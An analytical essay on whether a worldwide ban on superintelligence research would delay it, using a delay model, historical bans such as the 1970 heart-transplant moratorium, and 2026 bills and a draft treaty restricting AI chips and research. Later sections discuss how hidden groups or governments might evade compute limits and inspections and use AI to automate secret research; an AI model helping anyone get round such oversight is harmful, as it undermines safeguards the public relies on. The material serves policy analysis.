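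Secrecy doesn't prevent original work, even by a few people. The Manhattan Project was secret and built the first atomic bomb in about three years. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography in secret, with few staff and hardly any equipment, before researchers working openly did. But both groups had salaries, secure premises and colleagues with the right clearance, and their governments helped them hide, whereas researchers who defied a worldwide ban would have to hide from their own governments.

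## How much delay is left when some researchers continue

Fewer researchers would work in hiding from their own governments than worked in the field before the ban, and most of them would get less done. The fourth premise of the argument against bans is that they would still develop the technology nearly as soon as an open field would, or that it would be more dangerous when they did. Nobody can measure any of this before a ban starts, but a simple model helps show what would have to be true for the premise to hold.

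### A model of delay

Suppose that a technology is *T* years away when a ban begins, and that the ban lasts *D* years. The remaining effort, *s*, is the share of the research that continues. The people who continue are *e* times as productive as before, so if *e* is 0.5, hiding halves what each of them gets done. Hidden research then moves at a fraction *r* of the field's old pace:

*r* = *e* × *s*^*λ*

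The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much a field speeds up when it adds people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because some of them repeat each other's work. A low λ helps people who defy a ban. After losing 95 percent of its effort, a field keeps 5 percent of its speed if λ is 1, but 22 percent if λ is 0.5.

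During the ban, hidden researchers do as much work as the open field would have done in *rD* years. If *rD* is less than *T*, they don't finish. Open research resumes at its old pace when the ban ends, and

delay = *D*(1 − *r*)

If *rD* is more than *T*, they finish in secret, *T*/*r* years after the ban began, and

delay = *T*(1/*r* − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a 20-year ban. All the inputs are illustrative.

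| Remaining effort (*s*) | Productivity (*e*) | λ | Years away (*T*) | Pace (*r*) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.025 | 19.5 years |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.112 | 17.8 years |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.112 | 15.9 years |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.316 | 4.3 years |

In the first two rows, the hidden researchers achieve so little that the delay is almost as long as the ban. In the third row, the technology was nearly ready, and they finish it after about 18 years. In the last row, which is close to what critics of bans expect, a tenth of the effort continues and hiding makes nobody less productive. The technology then arrives after a little over six years instead of two.

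The last row has twice the remaining effort and twice the productivity of the row above it. Doubling only the effort would cut the delay from 15.9 years to 10.6, while doubling only the productivity would cut it to 6.9. So if λ is 0.5, a government gains more delay by making every hidden researcher half as productive than by catching half of them. A productivity of 0.5 isn't an extreme guess, since scientists who lost contact with foreign colleagues in 1914 published about 30 percent less even though they could work openly.

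### How much a smaller field slows down

Economists have tried to measure λ because it affects how fast economies grow. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways of estimating the standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of technology. If *β* is positive, growth gets harder as technology advances, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. If *λ* is below 1, research output rises less than proportionally with the number of people working at the same time. Only *λ* matters for the model of delay, because hidden researchers have to find the same ideas that the open field would have found, so *β* slows both equally.

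Economists call the crowding problem "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes it as parallel research efforts duplicating each other. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example that two teams might write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Some work also has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to identify, carry out and test improvements, usually over several rounds, so no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

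Estimates of λ vary a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, a figure from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, though their main estimates assume a λ of 1. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2.

The lower figure for λ, 0.2, implies faster hidden research. With 5 percent of the effort and half the productivity, hidden research moves at 27 percent of the old pace. A 20-year ban then delays a technology that was ten years away by 14.5 years, and one that was two years away by only 5.3 years.

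For this purpose, 0.2 may be too low. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates they averaged vary widely. Studies that counted research workers tended to find higher values, and the effort that remains under a ban consists mostly of workers. Bad data can also push estimates down. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. An economist who used patents to measure effort would then find that effort hardly affects progress. They add that the data often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference.

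The table's λ of 0.5 is a compromise between 0.2 and 0.75. But nobody has estimated λ from a field that lost 95 percent of its researchers and continued in secret, and the relationship might be different after a loss that large.

The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a field's best researchers are the ones who defy a ban, a headcount would understate the remaining effort. But in Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. A hidden group with excellent theorists might still progress slowly if nobody in it could repair the equipment.

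The table also leaves out the growth that a ban prevents. If a field would have doubled in size every five years and its λ is 1, it would have done as much work in the next ten years as it would in about 22 years at its present size. A hidden group that stays small would therefore take longer to do that work than the formulas suggest.

### Merkle's 0.01 percent

Merkle dismissed even a ban that is 99.99 percent effective. We can assume, in his favor, that the remaining 0.01 percent of researchers lose nothing by hiding. If λ is 0.5, they work at 1 percent of the old pace, and a 20-year ban delays the technology by 19.8 years unless it was less than about ten weeks away. If λ is 0.2, they work at 16 percent of the old pace, and the ban still delays a technology that was ten years away by 16.8 years and one that was two years away by 10.6 years.

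Even these figures probably overstate how fast the remaining researchers would work. In a field of 10,000 people, the lower λ implies that one remaining researcher would work about a sixth as fast as all 10,000 together. Merkle's rule is wrong as a claim about speed unless λ is very close to zero.

But in the interview that Foresight Institute quotes, Merkle also said that backing away from a technology has "simply ensured that the most responsible parties will not develop" it. Kurzweil had the same worry, and it could be true even if the ban delayed the technology by 19 years.

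### How dangerous the holdouts would have to be

So far the model has treated a technology as a fixed amount of work, but researchers also discover things by luck. Suppose that an open field has a constant chance *h* of success per year. The chance that hidden researchers succeed during a ban of *D* years is then

1 − exp(−*rhD*)

where exp is the exponential function. Setting *r* to 1 gives the chance for the open field. With an *h* of 10 percent, the open field has an 86 percent chance of success within 20 years. Hidden researchers working at 0.112 of the old pace have a 20 percent chance.

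A 20-year ban like this one cuts the chance of success during the ban to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. It would raise the risk of disaster in that period only if each success by hidden developers were more than 4.3 times as likely to cause one as a success without the ban, though that threshold depends on the assumptions.

| Yearly chance in the open (*h*) | Hidden pace (*r*) | Success in the open | Success in hiding | How many times as dangerous |
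|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.112 | 18% | 2% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 0.112 | 86% | 20% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 86% | 42% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.112 | Almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 |

Kurzweil's argument is therefore weakest for a technology that is still unlikely to succeed and strongest for one that is nearly ready. It also gets weaker as the technology itself gets more dangerous. If even careful developers had a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, no one could be 4.3 times as likely to cause one, because 4.3 times 25 percent is more than 100 percent.

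Whether holdouts would pass the threshold depends on who they are. Scully and Sand, who made LSD in secret, cared about purity and weren't obviously more careless than a licensed manufacturer. He Jiankui was much more reckless than the scientists who held back. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill people, could be hundreds of times as dangerous as a university laboratory.

However, Aum would also have been dangerous without a ban, and open research gives such groups more weapons to copy. Kurzweil feared that a ban would give terrorists a monopoly, but without a ban they might get the technology sooner, from published research. A fair comparison has to include everyone who would misuse that research. Kurzweil could answer that publication also reaches the people who build defences. So the disagreement is partly about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, which varies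 between technologies. Publishing a software weakness lets the owners repair it, but a recipe for a virus may be useful to an attacker years before anyone has a vaccine.

Kurzweil's argument also gets stronger if we look beyond the 20 years. If careful developers have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster when they succeed, and hidden ones have a 30 percent chance, the ban lowers the risk during those 20 years from 8.6 percent to 6 percent. But there is a four in five chance that nobody has succeeded when the ban ends. Open research then resumes and eventually succeeds, which adds 8 percentage points if it is no safer than before. The total risk is 14 percent, compared with 10 percent without a ban.

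In this example, the ban lowers the long-run risk only if the extra years bring the danger of open development below 5 percent. So Merkle and Kurzweil have a good point about bans when the extra time isn't used to reduce that danger. A ban could still be worthwhile for someone who values 20 safer years for their own sake.

### Cheaper equipment

The model also holds *r* constant, but *r* may rise during a ban if tools improve, as they did for centrifuge builders.

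Computing is an extreme example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls about threefold each year. Other estimates in the paper range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Much of this improvement comes from research that an AI ban would probably restrict, so it wouldn't continue at that rate, though cheaper chips would still help researchers who continued.

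If *r* starts at 0.112 and doubles every ten years instead of staying constant, the delay falls from 17.8 years to 15.2 for a technology that was ten years away, and from 15.9 years to 9.6 for one that was two years away. Cheaper tools therefore reduce the delay most when a ban begins with the technology almost finished.

### Catching up after a ban

The model also assumes that open research resumes at its old pace, but a field might move faster after a ban. Researchers could use tools that other fields had developed during the ban, and students might rush into a subject that had been forbidden.

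With an *r* of 0.112 and a technology that was ten years away when a 20-year ban began, doubling the pace of research after the ban would reduce the delay from 17.8 years to 13.9. Even faster research could not reduce it below ten years, because the ban would end ten years after the technology was due. If the technology was instead 40 years away, research at double speed would make up all the lost progress about 18 years after the ban ended, two years before the technology was due. A temporary ban on a remote technology may therefore not delay its arrival.

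*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example of a field catching up. Climate scientists had long treated geoengineering, or deliberate intervention to cool the planet, as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

That rise in publications began from very few papers, and publishing research on cooling the planet is different from being able to do it. Researchers still had great trouble doing even small outdoor experiments. Harvard's planned flight in Sweden, for example, was cancelled. American stem cell scientists caught up with their foreign colleagues within about six years of Bush's funding restriction, while it was still in force. Soviet geneticists took far longer, largely because the ban had also stopped them from training students.

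A field can also progress more slowly after a ban ends than it did before. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction, as engineers gained experience. Starting around 1970, according to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and small design experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. This happened even though the industry never had to work in secret. If a banned field took five years to regain its old speed, and averaged half that speed until then, the delay would grow by two and a half years.

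### Lost safety research

Open development may become safer during a ban, depending on what researchers can still study. AI Impacts describes a circular problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. A ban that covers safety research could create the same problem. In that case, open development would be as dangerous twenty years later as before, and the total risk in the example above would have risen from 10 percent to 14 percent.

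A government could try to avoid this by banning only the most dangerous experiments and paying for research on protection, which is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. But it can't always separate dangerous experiments from protective research, because sometimes people can learn to make a procedure safer only by doing it, as was the case for heart surgeons in 1970.

### Norman Shumway and the heart transplant

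In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first heart transplant from one person to another. The patient died 18 days later, but surgeons elsewhere hurried to try the operation. Stolf (2017), in *History of Heart Transplantation*, counts 102 transplants at 52 centres in 17 countries by the end of 1968. Patients kept dying, often because their immune systems rejected the new heart. Only 40 of the first year's patients lived beyond the ninth day, according to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*.

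In 1970 the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium, and most large hospitals stopped doing heart transplants. Surgeons did 50 in 1969, fewer than 20 in 1970 and 10 in 1971. Stolf names only four teams that continued through the 1970s, in Cape Town, Paris, Richmond, Virginia, and Stanford, California. Measured by the number of operations, effort in 1971 was about a tenth of what it had been in 1968.

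Norman Shumway's Stanford team, which had spent years perfecting heart transplants on dogs, reported in 1970 that 35 percent of its first 20 patients had lived for at least a year. According to Stanford Magazine's *A Surgeon with Heart*, surgeons could then detect rejection only from abnormal electrical signals in the heart, by which time it was usually too late. In the early 1970s Philip Caves, a Scottish surgeon working with Shumway, developed a way to take tiny samples of heart muscle through a blood vessel, so that doctors could see rejection starting. Stolf, a Brazilian surgeon who visited Stanford in 1977, bought one of the instruments used to take these samples from the man who made them in his garage, and used it for almost 400 biopsies.

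The breakthrough came from outside heart surgery. In 1971 Jean-François Borel, at the drug company Sandoz, discovered by chance that cyclosporine, a substance from a soil fungus, suppresses the immune system. Surgeons first used it in kidney transplants in 1978, and Stanford used it in heart transplants in 1980. *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how the drug later allowed hospitals around the world to resume heart transplants. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival after a heart transplant rose from below 50 percent to over 80 percent.

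Shumway's case shows that remaining effort can be much more valuable than its size suggests, because one of the best teams was among those that stayed. In the model, that might mean an *e* above 1. Critics of bans could go further and cite him as proof that a few stubborn people can carry a whole field. His team also did the kind of safety research that a strict ban would have stopped.

But Shumway had none of the handicaps of underground research. The moratorium was only a recommendation, so he could operate legally in a university hospital, publish his results and train visitors like Stolf. His team also needed cyclosporine, a drug that somebody else found by accident. If all 52 centres had continued through the 1970s, they would probably still have had to wait for it, and many more patients would have died in the meantime. The moratorium may therefore have delayed successful transplants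 very little, mostly because nobody had stopped research on the immune system. A ban on one field may likewise cause little delay if the missing discovery could come from a neighbouring field that remains legal.

### Long delays on record

Under the model, delays of a decade or more appear possible, and some historical delays were much longer. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. People in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so even an imaginary ban can deter inventors and investors. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although no law prohibited it.

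Maas also lists technologies that governments considered and dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

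AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated. One case is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

| Technology | When restraint began | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | 1974, when someone proposed it | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
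| Nuclear power, in some countries | Between 1964 and 2011 | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local protests and political decisions |
| Vaccine challenge trials | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during covid | Ethics committees get blamed for harm, but not for delay |

These estimates are rough. In its summary of the cases, AI Impacts says only that covid challenge trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives. It also doubts that the figures measure how tempted people were to develop the technology, because those who could have done so wouldn't necessarily have received the benefits. A drug company that got a vaccine approved a month earlier would have saved lives without earning much more money. If it had ignored medical ethics to do so, other doctors might have shunned it.

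Most of these cases are poor tests of the fourth premise because few involve people who kept trying to develop the technology after others had stopped. For example, hardly anyone was secretly trying to build Teller's bomb or a forbidden sawmill. The cases are better evidence against the first premise, since they include valuable or militarily attractive technologies that few people pursued after the authorities or their colleagues turned against them. Maas found that a country was more likely to hold back on its own when a technology needed many steps before it produced benefits, when one institution controlled it or when the public disliked it.

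### What history leaves out

Maas thinks his list may be too short because cases of restraint are easy to overlook. People remember weapons that armies used and treaties that failed, but a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when officials may have dropped it because they feared the risks or wanted to keep a treaty.

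Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that its staff look for cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint fails, because the staff aren't looking for failures. Some technologies on such lists were also impractical. Maas acknowledges that some governments stopped because they thought a technology wouldn't work or would cost too much, and a project that failed for technical reasons isn't evidence about the effect of a ban.

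The most troubling gap in the evidence comes from successful secrecy. If a group completes a banned technology and keeps it secret, historians will record the ban as a success. Someone listing abandoned weapons in 1985 might well have included germ weapons because of the 1972 convention, even though tens of thousands of people in the Soviet Union were working on them.

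## What hidden AI research could achieve under a ban

The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. A secret AI project might need far fewer, and most of what it produced would be software, which is easy to hide and copy. But the most capable AI systems have needed data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. The delay from a ban on superintelligence would depend largely on how far researchers could get without such data centres, and on whether anyone could build one in secret.

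### The proposed bans

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (3 September 2026), the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill he had prepared with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

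Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much broader than the usual one because it includes AI that only equals people. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet it.

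In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drew it up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the text, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Under the draft, anyone who intentionally tried to develop such a system could go to prison for life, as could anyone who tried to automate AI research. A defendant couldn't escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to do good, which is the defence an ideologically motivated researcher would be most likely to plead.

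Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures. Bills like Sobel's very rarely pass without government support. The Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI only on 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

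On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on AI that people can control, with openness about risks and independent checks on developers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes Burnham as warning that AI able to build itself without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point", but Burnham did not propose banning it.

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricted both chips and research:

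- Nobody could train an AI system with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities.
- Research that moved AI toward superintelligence, or that made the treaty harder to verify, would be illegal.

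Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what Mark Hunt put into Clonaid's laboratory. The halt that Scher and colleagues describe could last for decades. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it, so they also describe smaller steps toward it, starting with measures to build trust between countries.

### The main objections

The British government instead thinks existing regulators should control most AI "at the point of use", according to a minister's reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That suits a medical chatbot, which can't hurt patients until someone uses it, but it is a poor fit for superintelligence if the danger begins while a company is still training or testing the system.

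Many people also object that other countries would carry on, and Scher and colleagues largely agree when the ban is national. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American level in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want a ban, but their estimates imply that the American bill would gain very little time by itself. Sanders and Casar seem to recognise this, since their bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. A British ban would probably gain even less time, because although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Google could do the same research in California.

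Another objection is that a government could use the treaty's powers to oppress people, since it would track researchers and put most AI chips under official control. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, might gain unrivalled power. That reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close, since someone who expects it in 2080 would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

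The objection that research would go underground is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues admit that a government inside the treaty might run a secret project, and that other leaders might then have to choose between tolerating the risk and building superintelligence themselves. But they don't think driving out careful developers would make the work much more dangerous, because they think even careful developers don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Someone who trusts the leading companies to build it safely has much more reason to worry about a secret laboratory replacing them.

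### Why better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

Developers can make AI more capable with better algorithms, better data or more compute (the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems). With a better algorithm, they can reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

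*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware controls can't completely stop progress, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company cut off from the best chips by American export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta spent 30.8 million, on better chips, training a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, though, and the company's chief executive said that its problem was the ban on chips, never money. His statement suggests that better algorithms had not fully made up for the missing chips.

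Sixteen chips would take about 20 years to do 2.8 million chip-hours of work, even if a model of that size fitted into their memory. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, the same job would take them nine months after three years of progress, and one month after five. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring home computers would be wrong and might not work anyway. They would rather restrict the work of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can improve the most capable AI systems.

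They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the treaty's limits would hardly affect it.

Stopping an algorithm from spreading would be about as hard as stopping the spread of encryption programs in the 1990s. A restriction on research therefore has to work mostly before anyone discovers the algorithm.

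### What a few chips were enough to discover

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, studied how much compute researchers had needed for past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

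Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to dramatically slow how fast algorithms improve.

The transformer's inventors at Google, for example, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. By Barnett's figures, eight H100s running at half their maximum speed could repeat all the training in the original paper in about three hours.

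These figures leave out a lot of work. Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers, so he missed failed attempts, earlier research that the inventors built on, and later tests showing that an idea still worked in larger models. He also couldn't include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and let their machines run for longer.

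The amount of hardware used to develop innovations also roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, far more than a private group could easily buy or hide. The trend may mean that researchers have already found many of the innovations that need little hardware, but company budgets were also growing, so it doesn't prove that later discoveries require so much.

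### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much algorithms help developers of different sizes. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations caused the improvement.

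They trained small models, removed one modern feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most features saved less than half of the compute. Even with generous allowances for features they didn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They projected this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers had improved efficiency about 350-fold. The switch and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for most of the progress they could explain.

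Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Over such a long projection, a small error in the trend would change the 350 figure a lot. They also may not have found the best way to train LSTMs. But their main result, that the advantage of transformers grows with scale, already appears within the range they tested.

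Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues because they measured different things. Barnett measured how much compute it took to develop an innovation, and counted minor and major improvements equally. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much an innovation helped people with different amounts of compute. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but was very valuable to companies that later trained large models with it.

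A small hidden group could therefore make discoveries without gaining much from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of compute, algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold over the same period. That is about 1.3-fold a year, so anyone with few chips may fall far short of the threefold yearly improvement that worries the treaty's supporters.

Such a group might also overlook its best ideas or trust bad ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. The rule was wrong for large models, partly because they had derived it from small ones. A group limited to a few chips could make the same kind of mistake and have no way to discover it.

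An idea could be much more useful to a government with a secret data centre than to a small group, so much of the danger from underground research would depend on whether the results reached someone with many chips. Researchers who shared everything online would be easier to catch, but their work might also help such a government more.

### Who would break the ban

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, returned to the problem of hidden research in June 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: governments with secret projects, known AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

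Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have the most expertise, but the authorities know where they are, and they generally obey the law. Inspectors could work in their offices and check their code. But a government could protect a secret project with its intelligence services and build a data centre for it, as the Soviet Union built laboratories for germ weapons.

Scher expects some of the academics and other poorly resourced researchers to be ideologically motivated. This group would presumably include people who want machines to succeed humanity, if any of them carried on. He thinks the group would probably progress, "if at all", either slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a completely new approach to AI.

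Scher offers no data for this judgement, but it fits the evidence on chips fairly well, because someone with a few H100s could test new ideas but couldn't train a large model. The possibility of a new approach is harder to assess. Most AI researchers now work on methods that benefit from more chips, so a ban that took away the chips would give the researchers who carried on a reason to look for methods that don't. Barnett also thinks strict limits could push research in this direction. Any one group's odds of success might be tiny, but nobody has a good way to estimate them.

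#### The estimate of 1 to 10 percent

Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. His reasons are that most people and companies obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would carry a stigma.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that a law against publishing better algorithms would deter 99.9 percent of people. Scher guesses that 1 to 10 percent of research effort would continue, which is 10 to 100 times as much as their figure implies, if effort is proportional to the number of people. Both guesses come from supporters of a ban, and neither is based on a survey or a past case. Scher's does at least cover a wide range. If tens of thousands of people can do this research, 1 to 10 percent could mean anything from a hundred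 people to several thousand.

In the model of delay from the previous section, with λ at 0.5 and hidden researchers half as productive as before, research would continue at 5 percent of its old pace if 1 percent of the effort remained, and at 16 percent if 10 percent remained. If a technology was two years away, a 20-year ban would delay it by 19 years in the first case and 10.6 years in the second.

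The same figures show how quickly hidden research might erode a limit on chips. If the compute needed falls threefold for each year of research at the old pace, it would fall about threefold over the whole 20 years with 1 percent of the effort, and about 32-fold with 10 percent. Sixteen chips would then do the work of about 50 today in the first case and 500 in the second. With the larger improvement, they could train something like DeepSeek-V3 in about seven months, but that model dates from December 2024 and anyone can already download it. A small group using anything like current methods still could not train a system far beyond the best of 2026.

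A government with a secret data centre wouldn't be bound by the 16-chip limit, so its project could be much more dangerous even if the rest of the field had almost disappeared. Cheaper and faster chips would help small groups too, unless the ban also stopped progress in chips.

### Looking for secret data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban. Researchers could use one to test ideas or to run AI systems that do research. A large one needs a building, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, all of which intelligence agencies could look for. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100 chips in the world.

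He lists 28 measures that might help prevent or detect hidden work. He expects informers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. For known companies, he favours automated checks of their code and chip use. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, which would make it harder to develop an algorithm in secret and then use it in a large legal data centre.

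Informers could do a lot to expose hidden research, but the scientists who knew what He Jiankui was doing didn't expose him. Scher suggests rewards, legal protection and asylum for informers and their families, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial crimes. A reward could tempt a supplier or a disillusioned member, though it might not tempt someone who shares the group's beliefs.

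Some of the other measures have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member state, but no country has ever done so. Scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening people.

Enforcement could also harm people who never broke the law. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspections could leak commercial or military secrets. A system that monitored researchers' computers could also record their private conversations, and a government might keep using the system after the danger had passed. Scher suggests that automated checks report only suspected violations to a human inspector. This would protect privacy better than letting officials read everything, but people would still have to trust that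 nobody broadened the checks.

The line between forbidden and permitted research would also cause problems. Scher and colleagues want a narrow restriction but admit that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A method that makes training cheaper could help a hospital as well as someone building superintelligence. Safety researchers also need to experiment on capable models, and the treaty's supporters want the halt to last until safety research succeeds. If inspectors took months to approve each experiment, waiting for approval could use up much of the time the ban was supposed to provide.

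### When AI does the research

So far, hidden researchers have needed both skilled people and chips. If AI could do the research, they might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. That would remove several handicaps that usually slow secret groups. A few people could use AI in place of experts they couldn't safely recruit, and ask it to criticise work they couldn't show to outsiders.

Smaller groups would also be less likely to get caught. At the same illustrative risk of 1 percent per member per year, three people would have a 74 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years, while a hundred would have almost no chance.

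AI could already do part of this work in 2026. Scher wrote in June that the leading companies were trying to automate their engineering and research, though people still played an important part. He expected AI to do substantially more of the work within several years. He thought it would probably do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect.

Those companies have huge numbers of chips, and experts who can check what the AI produces. A hidden group couldn't safely pay to use their models, because the companies could see what it was doing. It would therefore have to run a model on its own chips.

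The British government's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter in November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Institute said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). ControlAI wants to make automated AI research a crime before that is known.

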